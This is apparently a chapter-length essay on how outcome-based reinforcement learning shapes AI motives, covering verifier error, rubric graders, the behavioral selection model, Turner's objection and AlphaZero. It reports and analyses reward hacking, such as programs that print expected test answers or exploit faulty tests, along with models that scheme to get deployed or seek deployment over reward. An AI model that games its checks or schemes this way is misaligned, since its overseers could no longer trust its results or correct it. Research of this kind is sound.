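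Zhang and colleagues recovered 90% of the gain from training by letting the trained model choose about 4% of the tokens while the base model wrote the rest. Those few choices redirected whole solutions, so the number of changed words is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. This applies to goals too, because a model could keep almost all of its human-sounding prose and differ only where it decides what to do.

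A change in a model's language might come with a change in its goals, since a model trained on archaic bird names also took on a 19th-century outlook. But those names are typical of a kind of writer the model knew from its training text. Hardly anyone writes like o3, so it's unclear what character its vocabulary would suggest. That vocabulary may only be a way of reaching answers, like R1-Zero's mixed languages. A direct test would train two copies of a base model, one with DeepSeek's language reward and one without, and put both in situations where different goals lead to different actions. If both copies chose the same actions, that would suggest the strange language doesn't reflect different goals.

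Strange language makes a model's goals harder to study, because testers can learn less from reading its reasoning. Outcome rewards are one cause of this problem, and better pretraining is another, because it lets models do more without visible reasoning.

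## Which goals can be rewarded: the limits set by checking

When models learned something new from chess puzzles and robot-sorting puzzles, a program could immediately check whether each attempt had succeeded. Much of what people might want a capable AI to aim at can't be checked this way. If developers can reward only what they can check, outcome training might produce only a narrow set of goals.

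A verifier doesn't inspect goals. It inspects some part of an attempt's result, such as a final number, a program's output or the bank balance at the end of a simulation, and converts it into a score. Write $o(y)$ for the part of attempt $y$ that the verifier inspects. For a task $x$, the reward is then

$$r = v(x, o(y))$$

Two attempts with the same $o(y)$ earn the same reward, even if they differ in other ways. Suppose developers want an assistant to write programs that other people can easily maintain, but their verifier only runs the programs. A clear program and an unreadable one with the same output get the same score, so the reward doesn't favor the clear one. The developers could also score the length of functions and the number of comments, but training would then favor short functions and many comments, which is not quite the same as being easy to maintain. To use outcome rewards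 to train for a goal, developers must be able to inspect something that differs depending on whether the model pursues that goal.

### What makes a result checkable

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) proposes as a general law that the more easily a task's solutions can be checked, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, developers can check many at once, the check closely tracks quality, and it can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. As evidence, Wei notes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved them. But he adds that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so we can learn little from this record about tasks that are hard to check.

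Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a similar account in November 2025. He described verifiability as the extent to which an AI can practice something. Practice requires an environment that can be reset after each attempt, permits a great many attempts, and rewards each one automatically.

Wei and Karpathy were writing about which tasks AI will learn to do well. Developers who want to instill a goal need the same things, plus results that are hard to fake. Wei comes close to this when he requires a check to track quality closely, but he calls this "low noise", which suggests accidental errors, and training rewards a model for finding errors in the check. So a goal is checkable if its results arrive soon, take few resources to test, and are hard to fake, and if developers can reproduce them.

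A correct mathematical proof meets these conditions almost perfectly. A model can write its proof in Lean, a formal language with a program that accepts only valid steps. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) gives Lean proofs as an example of work that is much easier to check than to produce. But someone still has to state the theorem in Lean, and if the statement leaves out a condition, a model may be able to prove something trivial and earn full reward.

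Profit in a simulated business also works well as a reward. A simulation can run through a year of trading in minutes, developers can restart it with the same customers and the same random events, and reading the final bank balance takes almost no work. The profit is harder to fake when the simulation is more realistic. If the simulated customers never sue or complain, the most profitable strategy may be to take deposits and ship nothing.

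Good medical advice is much harder to check. Wei notes that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits people in general. Even when a patient recovers, it is hard to tell whether the advice helped, because nobody can see how the same patient would have done with different advice. Reassuring advice may also please patients more than advice that helps them. Developers can quickly check whether advice matches what doctors recommend, but a model rewarded for matching doctors could lose reward for giving better advice than they do.

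The goal of a just society meets none of the conditions for checking. People disagree about what justice requires, the effects of an institution can take generations to appear, and no one can repeat a country's history. Developers could instead reward a persuasive essay about justice, or a small income gap in a simulated economy, but a model could learn to do well at both without aiming at justice.

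Wei points out that work done in advance, such as writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests, can make a task far easier to check. A larger budget may therefore let developers reward goals that they couldn't reward on a smaller one.

### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier can pass a wrong result or fail a correct one. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how much of this error training can tolerate. Let $\delta_{\mathrm{FP}}$ be the share of wrong results that pass and $\delta_{\mathrm{FN}}$ the share of correct results that fail. The important quantity is

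$$J = (1-\delta_{\mathrm{FN}}) - \delta_{\mathrm{FP}}$$

which is the pass rate of correct results minus the pass rate of wrong ones. In their mathematical model of GRPO, the sign of $J$ decides the direction of learning on a task. If it is positive, wrong results die out. If it is negative, they take over, and at zero the reward gives training no direction.

GRPO strengthens or weakens each of a model's attempts at a task according to a score called the advantage. The table shows the average advantage under four verifiers, assuming half of the model's attempts at a programming task are correct.

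| Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | $J$ | Advantage of correct programs | Advantage of wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 80% | 30% | 0.5 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 50% | −0.1 | −0.10 | +0.10 |

The second verifier is wrong about a quarter of the time, but it still pushes the model toward correct programs, half as strongly as a perfect one would. Rad and colleagues conclude that when $J$ is positive, errors change how long learning takes but not its final result. They tested this by training a small Qwen model on Python tasks with artificially corrupted rewards. The model's accuracy on new tasks rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

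A verifier can be worse than chance if the person who wrote the tests made a mistake that models also make. Suppose the expected output of a calendar program skips February 29. Every correct program then fails, every program with the same leap-day bug passes, and $J$ is −1. A large collection can include a few tasks like this and still have a high average $J$.

A positive $J$ is less reassuring when the errors aren't random, because a test suite usually passes the same wrong programs every time. Suppose 1,000 attempts at a task consist of 500 correct programs, 499 ordinary wrong ones, and one that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected answers. The correct programs pass 90% of the time, because the machine running them sometimes times out. The ordinary wrong ones pass 5% of the time, and the one that prints answers always passes. At the start of training, $J$ is about 0.85.

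If each round simply keeps the attempts that pass and trains the model to reproduce that mix, 99.7% of attempts are correct after three rounds. But nearly all the remaining wrong programs print the answers, so $J$ has fallen to about −0.04. From then on the share of correct programs falls, and after about 59 rounds they are only as common as the programs that print the answers. Rad and colleagues note that pass rates can drift during training, in which case $J$ gives only the direction at that moment. They also expect tests to become less reliable as problems get harder and as models write more of the tests.

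Their analysis also shows that when several approaches to a task are all correct, a model trained with GRPO tends to end up using whichever one was most common in the starting model. If the approaches reflect different motives, training would favor whichever motives pretraining had made common, much as clipping may do under random rewards. A rarer approach could still become dominant in a particular run by chance, depending on which answers are sampled.

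### Rubrics, written principles and grading models

Developers can extend checking to tasks like medical advice by using a language model as the verifier. In the simplest version, the grading model reads a response and scores it. A rubric divides that judgment into smaller ones, and *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) proposed using rubrics as a training reward.

Suppose a user describes chest pain. Doctors might give five points for telling the user to call emergency services, two for asking about other symptoms, and one for using plain language. For each criterion $j$, with weight $w_j$, the grading model sets $c_j$ to 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. The reward is

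$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A response that gives the emergency advice in plain language but asks no questions scores 6 out of 8, or 0.75. This score is available in seconds, but nobody finds out what happened to the patient. The score also covers only what the doctors thought to write down.

A written principle can cover many tasks, so developers don't have to write a rubric for each one. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares two responses and picks the one that better follows a principle, such as avoiding harm. Developers then train a reward model on these choices.

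Both methods bring human data back into the reward. A short program can't tell whether advice is considerate, but a language model can make a reasonable guess because its training text contains many examples of considerate and inconsiderate behavior. The reward for considerate advice therefore depends on human text even if no person rates a response. The widening argument relies on the assumption that outcome rewards are not tied to human motives. That assumption fits an answer key or a test suite much better than it fits a grading model. A grading model also brings leanings from its own pretraining, as reward models based on Llama and Gemma did.

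But when a model does the grading, training rewards anything that model rates highly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. That is one commentator's impression and doesn't show how the model came to behave this way.

The forum essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* argues that most ordinary products probably have flaws that buyers would gladly pay to fix but don't notice, because they don't know what to look for. Companies therefore have little incentive to fix them. Likewise, if a grading model overlooks a kind of flaw, the model in training has little incentive to avoid it.

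Adding more grading models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) had models choose between possible next steps for the research in 19 recent machine learning papers. In some of the 80 comparisons, models consistently preferred a direction other than the one the paper's human authors had proposed, and different models often shared the preference. For instance, they tended to favor scaling up or generalizing a result. The human authors' choices weren't necessarily better, but the agreement suggests that a panel of models could share a bias that voting would not remove.

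### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, a judgment that no program can check. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

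Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Without agreement on which proposal was better, there was no reliable answer for a verifier to reward. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs for which a researcher was still strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart.

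That left 92 pairs. The researchers estimated that other experts would agree with the recorded choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and almost all the others scored close enough to 50% that they may have done no better than chance. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The 77% estimate is also approximate, since a stricter method gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs.

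We can convert these figures into Rad and colleagues' terms. If a grader picks the better of two proposals with probability $a$, good proposals win at rate $a$ and bad ones at rate $1-a$, so $J = 2a-1$. If we treat the recorded choices as correct, Fable 5 has a $J$ of 0.2 and the human experts have 0.54. If Fable 5's errors were random, training a model on its choices should still improve the model's proposals, but more slowly.

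Some of the errors were systematic. The researchers were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Giving the models the same instructions helped most of them, and Fable 5's score rose from 46% to 60%. But when two proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations still relied on that question 42% of the time. Hiding the question raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. A model trained on such choices would learn to echo the question, even though the grader was told in a written rubric to give this little weight. Baig and colleagues also found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

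More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. Better grading therefore takes more computation, and reinforcement learning may need millions of grades.

The test may underrate both models and people. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and noted that Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, since Fable 5 already scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. But general ability may not be enough, because Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are among the best models on general tests of AI agents and still scored near chance.

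Models do much better at research when they have a number to improve. Anthropic had AI agents try to reduce measurable alignment failures, and their best method for reducing deception outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. The comparison with TASTE isn't exact, because the tasks differ, but it fits Wei's law.

### Does checking narrow the range of goals?

Developers can directly reward only outcomes they can check. They can reward a model for producing a valid proof, but if they want it to promote a just society, they can reward only proxies for that goal.

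This limit doesn't favor human goals. One of Wei's examples of an ideal target is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a given size. Google's AlphaEvolve system tackles problems of this kind by generating candidates and scoring them. A program can score the attempts automatically, though few people would make this their main goal in life. Bostrom's machine whose only goal is to count grains of sand would be just as easy to reward in a simulation of Boracay. Kindness, justice and good judgment matter far more to people but are far harder to check. Compared with human ratings, automatic checks make it easier to train for simple, measurable goals, including some that no person has ever held.

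Developers can also use other methods to instill goals they can't check. Tice and colleagues, for example, changed how models behaved by adding stories about well-behaved AI to the pretraining text, without scoring any results. The need to check results limits reinforcement learning on outcomes, which is one of several methods developers combine in practice.

Rewarding a stand-in for the intended goal can widen the range of goals that training produces by accident. Suppose developers want good medical advice and reward responses that satisfy a rubric. In training, a model that aims at the patient's health may score the same as one that aims at satisfying the rubric or at sounding like a doctor. The less closely the rubric matches good advice, the more easily a model with one of these other aims can score as well or better.

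Different goals can earn the same reward even when the verifier is perfect. A model might write a valid Lean proof because it wants to know whether the theorem is true, because it wants the proof to pass, or because it wants to do what its developers asked. The verifier checks only the proof, so the reward can differ between these motives only if they lead to different proofs.

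## Why the same reward can produce different motives

Like the model that writes Lean proofs, a coding assistant could earn full reward while aiming to help the user, to pass the tests or to win its grader's approval. These aims lead to different actions only when circumstances change:

| Situation | Aims to help the user | Aims to pass the tests | Aims for the grader's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
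| The tests are sound | Fixes the program | Fixes the program | Fixes the program |
| One test is wrong | Leaves it failing and reports it | Makes it pass | Makes it pass, unless it expects the grader to object |
| There are no tests | Fixes the program | Has no particular reason to fix it | Does what it guesses a grader would like |

Researchers call the motive in such cases underspecified, because the reward determines what the model does in training but not why it does it. Training on more tasks helps only if different motives would lead to different behavior on some of them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) notes that competent reward-seekers may score just as well as models that share their developers' intentions.

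Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, fine-tuned a small model to answer multiple-choice questions as either of two characters. One character answered questions labeled A correctly and refused questions labeled B, and the other did the reverse. At first the model played each about half the time. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. After this training, the model played the first character almost always, and its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions but fell from 40% to zero on B questions. The questions were identical apart from the labels, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. The experiment shows that training can select a disposition with bad effects elsewhere. It does not show how often this happens when researchers haven't planted the dispositions, as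 they did here.

### Selection by behavior

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) gives a general account of which motives training selects. It defines a motive as something that pushes a model toward actions the model believes will lead to some result. A motive gains influence to the extent that it causes behavior that training reinforces. The definition includes motives much smaller than a goal, such as wanting every opening bracket to have a closing one.

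In the main example, a coding model's reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. Predicting how a motive will fare means tracing what it would make the coding model do and how much reward that would bring. A model motivated to pass only the correct tests does well, but it loses some reward whenever a test is wrong or the reward model gives high scores to something other than good code. A model motivated by reward avoids both losses.

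The exponential formula for ideal training with a penalty gives a sense of how much such a small difference matters. Treat each motive as a way of responding, and let $t = 1/\beta$ measure the amount of training. Suppose a helpful motive earns 0.90 on average and starts out 1,000 times as likely as a reward-seeking motive that earns 0.95. The odds of reward-seeking against helpfulness are then

$$\frac{1}{1000}\, e^{(0.95-0.90)\,t}$$

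The odds between the two motives become even when $0.05\,t = \ln 1000$, or after about 138 units of training. After another 138, they favor reward-seeking by 1,000 to 1. Starting odds of a million to one against reward-seeking would only double the time to reach even odds, to 276 units. If developers use better checking to cut the reward gap to 0.01, the original odds take 691 units to become even, and if they eliminate the gap, the odds never change.

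Real training may stop long before the better-rewarded motive catches up. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without learning some cheats that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them. Their account therefore combines selection with what they call implicit priors, meaning everything apart from reward that makes a motive more or less likely, including what the model learned in pretraining.

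### Motives that score best

Under this account, three kinds of motives can earn the maximum reward. Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something that leads almost directly to selection, such as reward. Schemers want to be selected because it would help them get something else later. For instance, a model that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run might write good code in training so that its developers deploy it, which would give it a chance to gain power. A kludge is a bundle of narrower motives, such as passing the tests and writing what the reward model scores highly, that together produce the behavior that earns the most reward.

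If the reward is flawed, the motive developers intended belongs to none of these families. Developers can make it more competitive by fixing the reward, or by changing the instructions to match what they reward, which is called inoculation prompting. If the instructions allow the model to exploit a faulty test, a model that wants to follow instructions no longer loses reward by leaving the test unexploited.

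When several families of motives earn the same reward, which one training produces depends on the implicit priors, and these favor different families. Far more long-term goals could motivate scheming than there are ways to seek reward, so a simple count favors schemers. But a schemer has to work out why good scores serve its long-term goal, while a reward-seeker can skip that step. If a schemer never has occasion during training to do anything except seek reward, the unused reasoning may disappear, leaving a reward-seeker. Kludges may need even less reasoning, since each is a habit tailored to one kind of task, but they give poor guidance on unfamiliar tasks.

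### Wanting reward, reinforcement or deployment

Reward is only one thing a fitness-seeker might want. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organization where Mallen and Shlegeris work, describes three cases:

- A model may want reward on the episode, meaning the whole set of actions that share one reward.
- It may want each action to earn as much reinforcement as possible. In standard theory, what reinforces an action is its return, the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones usually counting for less.
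- It may want deployment, so that it is the one doing the work after training, even at the cost of some reward.

When training gives one reward at the end of each episode, as R1-Zero's does, a model that wants reward on the episode behaves the same as one that wants each action reinforced. The two can behave differently if developers score the steps separately, because a model that cares only about its current action may pass up something that would increase the reward for later steps.

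An "honest test" would distinguish models that want reward from models that want deployment. Developers truthfully offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless in an isolated setting. A model that wants reward on the episode should accept, even if it knows that its developers will then retrain it, while one that wants deployment should refuse so that it still looks well behaved. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and developers who keep retraining models that accept may end up with models that want deployment or have learned to distrust such offers.

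Redwood Research considers all of these motives about as plausible as ordinary reward-seeking, because each is a simple aim that applies to every task and needs no reasoning about distant goals. Human text may still influence which one a model develops. The forum post *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) suggests that early in training, models may seek reward for every copy of themselves, because people write about an AI model as one individual with one name.

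These motives can be easier to satisfy than a schemer's. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) argues that developers could often give a fitness-seeker nearly everything it wants while giving up little, whereas a schemer may need control of the whole world's resources to achieve its goal. These motives also resemble some human ones. People study to pass the exam rather than to learn the subject, and some care more about getting a job than about doing it well, so a base model's training data includes many characters with similar aims.

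### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

If reward-seeking and task-specific habits can both earn full marks, something else has to explain why one would displace the other. *Physics of RL* (2026), a forum post, explores one possibility with a toy model. It sorts every attempt by whether the model reasoned about how to earn reward. In training environment $i$, the average reward is

$$r_i = p_i\, s_i + (1-p_i)\,\ell_i$$

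where $p_i$ is the share of attempts with such reasoning, $s_i$ is their average reward, and $\ell_i$ is the average reward of the rest.

Training raises $p_i$ as long as $s_i$ exceeds $\ell_i$. It also improves both skills, each one faster the more often the model uses it. With a single environment, reward-seeking prevails if it starts with a large enough advantage in skill, or if the model gets better at it quickly enough. Otherwise the ordinary skill catches up first, and training no longer favors reward-seeking.

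Adding environments favors reward-seeking because a habit learned in one environment can be useful in others. Checking for leap days helps only in programs that handle dates, but working out what the grader will accept could help in mathematics, programming and customer service, so every environment strengthens that habit. In the simulations, reward-seeking took over once there were enough environments, and the rarer it was at the start, the more environments it needed. This relationship was close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

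The result assumes that both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score, that reward-seeking scores higher on average at the start, and that it carries over between environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. It also assumes that thinking about the grader has no drawbacks and that getting better at the task itself does not improve attempts that involve thinking about reward. The last assumption is probably unrealistic, according to the post. One commenter objects that if a model needs the ordinary skill anyway, the extra step of thinking about reward may not be worth learning, and adds that arithmetic also carries over between tasks but isn't a form of reward-seeking.

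The post calls its conclusion a hypothesis and proposes testing it on small language models. If it is right, adding environments to make a model more broadly capable could also make its motives more uniform, because one general motive would replace many local ones. That would reduce the accidental variety in goals, but the remaining goal would not be the one developers intended.

### Starting points and lucky early attempts

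The exponential formula keeps tied motives at their starting odds, whereas in Rad and colleagues' analysis GRPO favored whichever correct approach was most common at the start. Geodesic, a research group, examined a similar effect in July 2026 with a toy model in which training adjusts a score $\theta_i$ for each motive or action. The higher the score, the more often the model uses it. On average, a training step changes the score in proportion to

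$$\pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $\pi_i$ is how often the model uses option $i$, $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward. If two options pay equally well, the more common one gets the larger boost simply because it comes up more often. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that its lead over the other then keeps growing for as long as some worse option remains.

The effect can be large. Suppose 90% of attempts fail, 6% succeed with helpfulness as the motive, and 4% succeed with reward as the motive. By the time this rule has cut failures to 1%, helpfulness accounts for about 92% of the successes, up from 60%. If the starting shares were reversed, reward-seeking would account for about 92% instead.

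A head start also lasts much longer under this rule when the rarer motive earns more reward. In the exponential formula, a head start 1,000 times as large only doubled the time the rarer motive took to catch up. Under this rule, it makes that time about 1,000 times as long, because a rare motive gets very small updates. How long human-like motives persist when a rival motive earns slightly more reward may therefore depend on details of the training algorithm.

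Geodesic also considered a model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly but can cheat successfully on all of them. If honest work and cheating start out equally common, the model learns to cheat. If cheating starts out rare enough, the model learns honest work first, then switches to cheating with enough further training. When training samples only a few attempts at a time, a few early successes at cheating, by chance, can make the model settle on cheating even from a starting point that would otherwise have led to honest work.

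This toy model covers one task and a few fixed options, each with its own score. In a real network, the options share weights, and training can change a motive itself as well as how common it is. Geodesic presents the model as an aid to intuition, not as proof that language models behave this way.

An experiment with small but real networks supports the broader idea that training history matters. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) rewarded 108 agents for reaching objects such as a red cross in mazes. Most learned one target and then another. They then gave the agents pairs of objects and recorded which they went to first. The choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted which one agents would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Shape generally mattered more than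 color, though the reward hadn't favored either. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, and when two targets shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change what the agent preferred at the end.

Starting points also affect language models, but the effects can fade. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning that trained models on synthetic documents about how their developers wanted them to behave. Depending on the documents, two models could then learn different values from identical fine-tuning. But in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, models trained on documents about aligned AI behaved like those trained on documents about misaligned AI on agentic tests, which were very different from the documents. Additional reinforcement learning affected behavior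 on those tests more than the starting point did. Tice and colleagues had left open whether the benefits of their stories about well-behaved AI would survive this kind of training, and OpenAI's result gives reason to doubt that they would.

### Turner's objection

The researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that people who expect AIs to seek reward misunderstand what reward does. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The robot is processing information about trash and bins at those moments, so training strengthens the computations that deal with trash but doesn't automatically create a desire for the button press. If the robot later learns how the button works, it still has a reason not to press it, because rewarding itself for pressing the button could train it to stop putting trash away.

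Turner also denied that selecting for reward must produce reward-seekers. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, selecting agents for reward favors those that like red objects just as strongly as those that seek reward. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet most people don't make that their main aim.

Mallen and Shlegeris accept much of this. They use Turner's trash example to explain how reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, and they agree that a model can earn full reward without caring about reward. They describe what evolution gave people as a kludge. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen (2026) uses human differences in curiosity, risk-taking and the desire for status to show how motives that selection once favored can lead people to very different lives today.

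They disagree with Turner's argument mainly about flawed rewards. Suppose the person with the button checks only whether the floor looks clean. A robot that cares about trash will sometimes spend time on trash nobody can see, while one that cares about the button will hide the trash under the rug. The second motive now earns more reward, so selection favors it if the robot ever tries hiding trash. General motives also have an advantage over specific ones when training keeps presenting new tasks.

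The motive also depends on when a model learns about reward. Turner reasoned that an agent would form other values before it knew enough about reward to want it. Language models already know about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about grading can occur early and get stronger. Turner conceded this in 2025 and now considers reward-seeking more likely, but he still predicts that standard training won't spontaneously produce a model that reliably prefers reward to finishing the task when it can't have both.

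Part of the remaining dispute is about definitions. Turner's prediction concerns models that try to influence the reward signal itself, and a model that writes the expected answers into its program to pass a test isn't necessarily doing that. Redwood uses "reward-seeker" more broadly, to include any model whose goal is to do well by whatever criteria its training uses. Turner's prediction could therefore be right even if reward-seekers in Redwood's sense become common.

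### Which goals get through

Most conceivable goals would reduce a model's reward. A coding model that cared only about counting grains of sand, like Bostrom's imagined machine, would neglect its code to count sand, and training would remove the motive. The motives that survive are those that lead to highly rewarded work on the actual tasks: doing what the developers want where the checks are accurate, passing the checks themselves, doing well by the grader's standards, being chosen for deployment, and bundles of narrower habits. The bundles could differ greatly between models, but each would consist of motives that led to reward on some of the tasks.

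Scheming is the exception, because it could let almost any goal survive training. A capable model that wanted to count grains of sand might write excellent code in order to get deployed, and training would then not select against that goal. But the model has to acquire the goal first. While it only writes good code, the reward is the same whether it wants to count sand or make paperclips, so which goal it has depends on the starting model and chance. The paperclip goal that Claude Opus 4 stated to Marks and colleagues, for instance, probably came from its training text. So even a schemer with a terrible goal could have gotten it from human text.

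Selection during training may not permanently fix a model's motives. Mallen thinks that reflection, which the behavioral selection model leaves out, might be the main source of AI motives, and that models may also pick up motives from one another once they share memories and learn during deployment. Fitness-seeking seems especially likely to change in these ways, because the goal of getting a high score gives a model little guidance when its behavior isn't scored.

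## Game-playing agents trained without human data

When a language model shows an unexpected motive after reinforcement learning, the reward may have produced it or may only have strengthened something the model learned from human text. Game-playing programs that start from random weights and train without human data can't have learned goals from such data, so any goals they have must come from their rewards, their environments and the way people designed them.

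### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from human games. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist had found good rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn to judge positions, at first from databases of games. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from self-play, in which a program plays copies or earlier versions of itself. In December 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The researchers gave their algorithm, AlphaZero, the rules of each game but no human games, and trained a separate network for each.

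AlphaZero learns by repeating four steps:

1. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a value, $v$, which estimates the final result.
2. A tree search uses these outputs to look ahead. It simulates many continuations, favoring moves that the network rates highly and moves it has not yet tried much. How often it visits each move gives a new set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.
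3. AlphaZero picks moves for both sides from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ until the game ends. The rules then give the result, $z$: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. Training moves $v$ toward $z$ and $\mathbf{p}$ toward $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the improved network plays the next games.

The quantity that training reduces is

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

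where the last term keeps the network's weights, $\theta$, small. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 5%, but the search finds that it leads to good positions and spends 60% of its visits on it. Training then pushes the 5% toward 60%. Every move therefore comes with a target, whereas R1-Zero got only one grade for a whole attempt.

Self-play also avoids the problem that a language model can't learn tasks it never solves. A beginner playing an equal beginner wins about as often as it loses, so even random play produces some results to learn from. The opponent then improves at the same rate as the player.

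Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published the full results in 2018:

| Game | Training time | Time to overtake an earlier program | Final match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 2 hours (Elmo) | Won 91.2% of games against Elmo |
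| Go | 13 days | 30 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee) | Won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |

The times are short because 5,000 specialized chips generated the games. AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while examining about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish.

### Old openings and new ideas

AlphaZero rediscovered much of what people already knew about chess. During training it found, and often played, each of the twelve most popular human openings. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that many human chess concepts can be read from the network's internal activity, although AlphaZero never saw a human game. Some human-like ideas can evidently be learned from the structure of chess without human data, but this finding doesn't show whether the same is true of motives.

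AlphaZero also made moves that strong players had learned to avoid. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) quotes the shogi champion Yoshiharu Habu, who said that AlphaZero stayed in control even after moving its king to the center of the board, which went against shogi theory and looked dangerous. In chess, it gave up pieces early for advantages that helped it much later in the game.

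According to the chess news site ChessBase, nearly every player in the 1500s seems to have begun by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and other first moves gained acceptance over centuries. AlphaZero instead began by trying every first move and then discarded most of them. Separately trained versions reached similar strength but preferred different openings. Repeated runs of the same training method thus produced different ways of winning, with no sign that the goal differed.

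Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people did not already have. They searched the network's activity for patterns that separated lines of play its search preferred from lines it rejected. They kept the patterns that another network could learn from examples and that human games did not explain well. Four grandmasters tried puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles. The share of puzzles on which each found AlphaZero's move rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. There were only four players, and chance or practice may explain part of the improvement. But all four improved, so strategies that a program finds without human data aren't necessarily beyond human understanding.

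Agents that start from human data can also find new strategies. AlphaGo was first trained on human games, yet its 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol overturned long-held ideas about Go.

### Does AlphaZero want to win?

These discoveries were new ways to reach a goal that the rules had fixed. Schut and colleagues point out that the final goal is the same in every chess position, while the intermediate goals vary.

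AlphaZero's sacrifices are good evidence that its goal is to win. The player with more pieces usually wins, so training might have produced a player that valued pieces for their own sake. Such a player would keep its queen even when giving it up would win the game. AlphaZero, like James's Romeo, changes its means when the usual ones no longer lead to its goal.

The designers of these programs could have chosen a different goal by scoring finished games differently. AlphaGo Zero maximized its chance of winning, while AlphaZero maximized its average result, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. These goals are equivalent in Go, where the programs' games always had a winner, but not in chess, which allows draws. Suppose one move leads to a win half the time and a loss half the time, while another leads to a win 40% of the time and a draw otherwise. The first move has the better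 chance of winning, but its average result is 0, compared with 0.4 for the second. The designers could also have rewarded losing. Within a game, designers can deliberately train an agent toward any outcome that a program can calculate from the board and that the agent can learn to bring about through self-play.

Some people doubt that such a program has a goal. The forum essay *Chess bots do not have goals* argues that "trying to win" describes a chess program only while it chooses among legal moves. The program doesn't object when its opponent cheats, set traps for weak players or look for more games to win. The essay adds that many different goals would lead to the same legal moves, and that training can't distinguish between them. A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, replied that chess programs do pursue goals, and that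 they are safe because they have so few possible actions.

The two sides are describing different ranges of circumstances. AlphaZero keeps steering toward a win as opponents and positions change. If somebody tips over the board, it has no way to detect this or put the pieces back, so its failure to react isn't evidence about what it is steering toward. "AlphaZero wants to win" therefore attributes a goal to it, but only within the game. The claim doesn't predict what a system with more ways to act would do after similar training.

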